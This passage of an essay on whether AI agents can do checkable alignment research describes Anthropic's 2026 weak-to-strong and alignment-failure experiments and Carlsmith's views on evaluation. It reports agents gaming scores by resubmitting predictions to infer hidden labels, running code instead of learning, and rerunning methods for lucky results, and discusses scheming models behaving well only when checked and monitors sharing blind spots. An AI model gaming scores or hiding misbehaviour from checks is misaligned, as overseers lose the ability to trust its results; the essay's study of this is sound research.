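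The contrast is weaker for failures that are visible and reversible. OpenAI, for example, could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update and learn from it. The argument applies to models that hide their misbehaviour or do irreversible damage. One commenter on the note replied that developers now release models more often, so each is only slightly more capable than the last. If that continues, evidence from one model may be a good guide to the next. Griffin lists disagreement about continuity between models as one possible source of the dispute.

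### Agents that improved a score

Two experiments at Anthropic in 2026 tested how well agents can do alignment research when a program scores it. The first concerned weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future system that is more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

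PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, the gap between them is 20 points. A student that reaches 75% after learning from the teacher has recovered 15 of those points, so its PGR is 15/20, or 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached 0.97 within five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

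The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit predictions for scoring any number of times, so they changed the prediction for a single example and used the score to infer the correct label. In a task about judging code, they ran the code instead of learning from the weak teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. Repeated scoring can inflate results even without deliberate cheating, because the agents keep whatever happens to do well on the test data.

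The agents' best method also worked on two other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Their second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but lowered performance in coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training system, the score rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78. The test on Sonnet 4 was a single trial with a simple way of extracting the model's judgements, so it doesn't show that the approach fails on larger models.

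The experiment supports part of Leike's case. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. They also warn that agents rewarded only for the score will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify.

To compute PGR, the researchers needed the correct labels, which they hid from the agents. People supervising a system more capable than themselves would not have those labels, which is why the problem is important. A trick that suited the data could also score as well as a general method. Testing on data from a different source is a standard precaution against such tricks, but some of them worked there too.

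### Ten failures with benchmarks

The second experiment covered failures that users might encounter in practice, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten such failures to reduce in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). For each failure, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks. An evaluator computed how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark, then took the geometric mean across benchmarks. Agents therefore had to improve every benchmark, since a method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, rather than the 27% an ordinary mean would give.

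Each failure had one further benchmark that the agents never saw. Their top method outperformed the original model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the methods chosen for further testing also helped models up to 4.7 times as large. Automated audits showed improvement on almost every failure. Methods developed against only one benchmark did not generalise, which suggests that a varied set of proxies can be much more trustworthy than any one of them.

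Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research. The agents' best methods beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had proposed ideas for. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, since the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and each winning method was chosen because it had the best of about 150 noisy scores.

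The benchmarks missed some of the methods' side effects. Every method had to pass a check that the model had not become less capable, but scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The methods still passed because the check's samples were too small to distinguish such a fall from chance. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly by agents that re-ran the same method hoping for a lucky score. The monitor was itself Claude Opus 4.8, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran and graded the audits. If these models share a blind spot, none of the checks would reveal it, a type of correlation that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

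In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best version, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the audit scores had also guided the search, so they are not independent evidence that the model was nearly as well aligned as the released one.

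Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them exist. The agents had no score to optimise for failures that nobody has identified, and half an hour of training per method left little room to study failures that appear only over days of work. The experiment also didn't test whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. It does show that alignment isn't always harder to check than ability, since agents can improve alignment scores for common, well-understood failures much as they improve scores for mathematics or code.

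### Judging the work and judging its source

The argument so far has been about judging research by reading or testing it, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith called output-focused evaluation in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Process-focused evaluation instead means judging whether the process that produced the work is trustworthy. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent such a good story. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be much weaker evidence.

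The distinction exposes a gap in one of Leike's arguments. In 2022 Leike argued that if nobody could evaluate alignment research, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. But people who read a colleague's paper usually have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, and Carlsmith notes that this may be harder to establish for an AI system. Researchers could therefore judge one another's work well enough but not the work of an agent that had learned to please them.

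Evidence about the process can come from a model's behaviour or from its internal activity. If researchers can grade easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones, they can train a model on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones. Success gives them some reason to trust it on the hard ones. They can also look for signs of deception in the model's internal activity. A scheming model could undermine the behavioural evidence by behaving well whenever researchers can check, so Carlsmith considers it especially important to detect or prevent scheming.

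Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. For some research, they only check whether a number went up. For what he calls normal science, they interpret experiments and test predictions, or check mathematics. For conceptual research, such as philosophy, they mostly have to rely on thinking about it, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement. He counts much of alignment research as normal science, which people have evaluated fairly well. He would automate the normal science first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the conceptual research.

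Anthropic's experiments mainly show that agents can improve a numerical score, which is the easiest of these cases. Bowkis and colleagues would press Carlsmith on whether normal science is easy enough to check, because interpreting an experiment on today's models includes deciding what it implies about more capable ones. Carlsmith agrees that mistakes can do more harm in alignment than in capabilities research. He takes some comfort that companies have commercial reasons to work on better evaluation, since drug research and business strategy also need it.

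### The question that divides them

The two sides agree more than their titles suggest. Both Leike and Bowkis et al. expect agents to do a growing share of alignment research and say that progress on hard fuzzy tasks has been slight. Neither treats human approval as proof that research is correct. Leike wrote in 2022 that work optimised for any proxy can be compelling but fundamentally flawed.

Leike disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues about whether people can check alignment research at about the level of a good human expert. Leike expects they can, because they can read and understand it, and alignment is their own field. Bowkis and colleagues think experts could understand every paper and still misjudge what the papers together imply about the next model. The factual question between them is how well a model's results on measures people can check predict a more capable model's behaviour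 in situations people cannot check. The improved audits of 2025 and the hidden benchmarks of 2026 are evidence that results carry over to new tests and to somewhat larger models, but they provide little evidence about models that surpass their evaluators.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to study this safely. Researchers could have non-experts with AI assistance supervise an agent on tasks that experts can judge, and measure how often their verdicts match the experts'. They could also give agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, and compare the agents' conclusions with the known results. Either test would give an error rate for judgements that nobody can score yet. But both use questions that some people can already answer, and those may be easier to judge than open ones.
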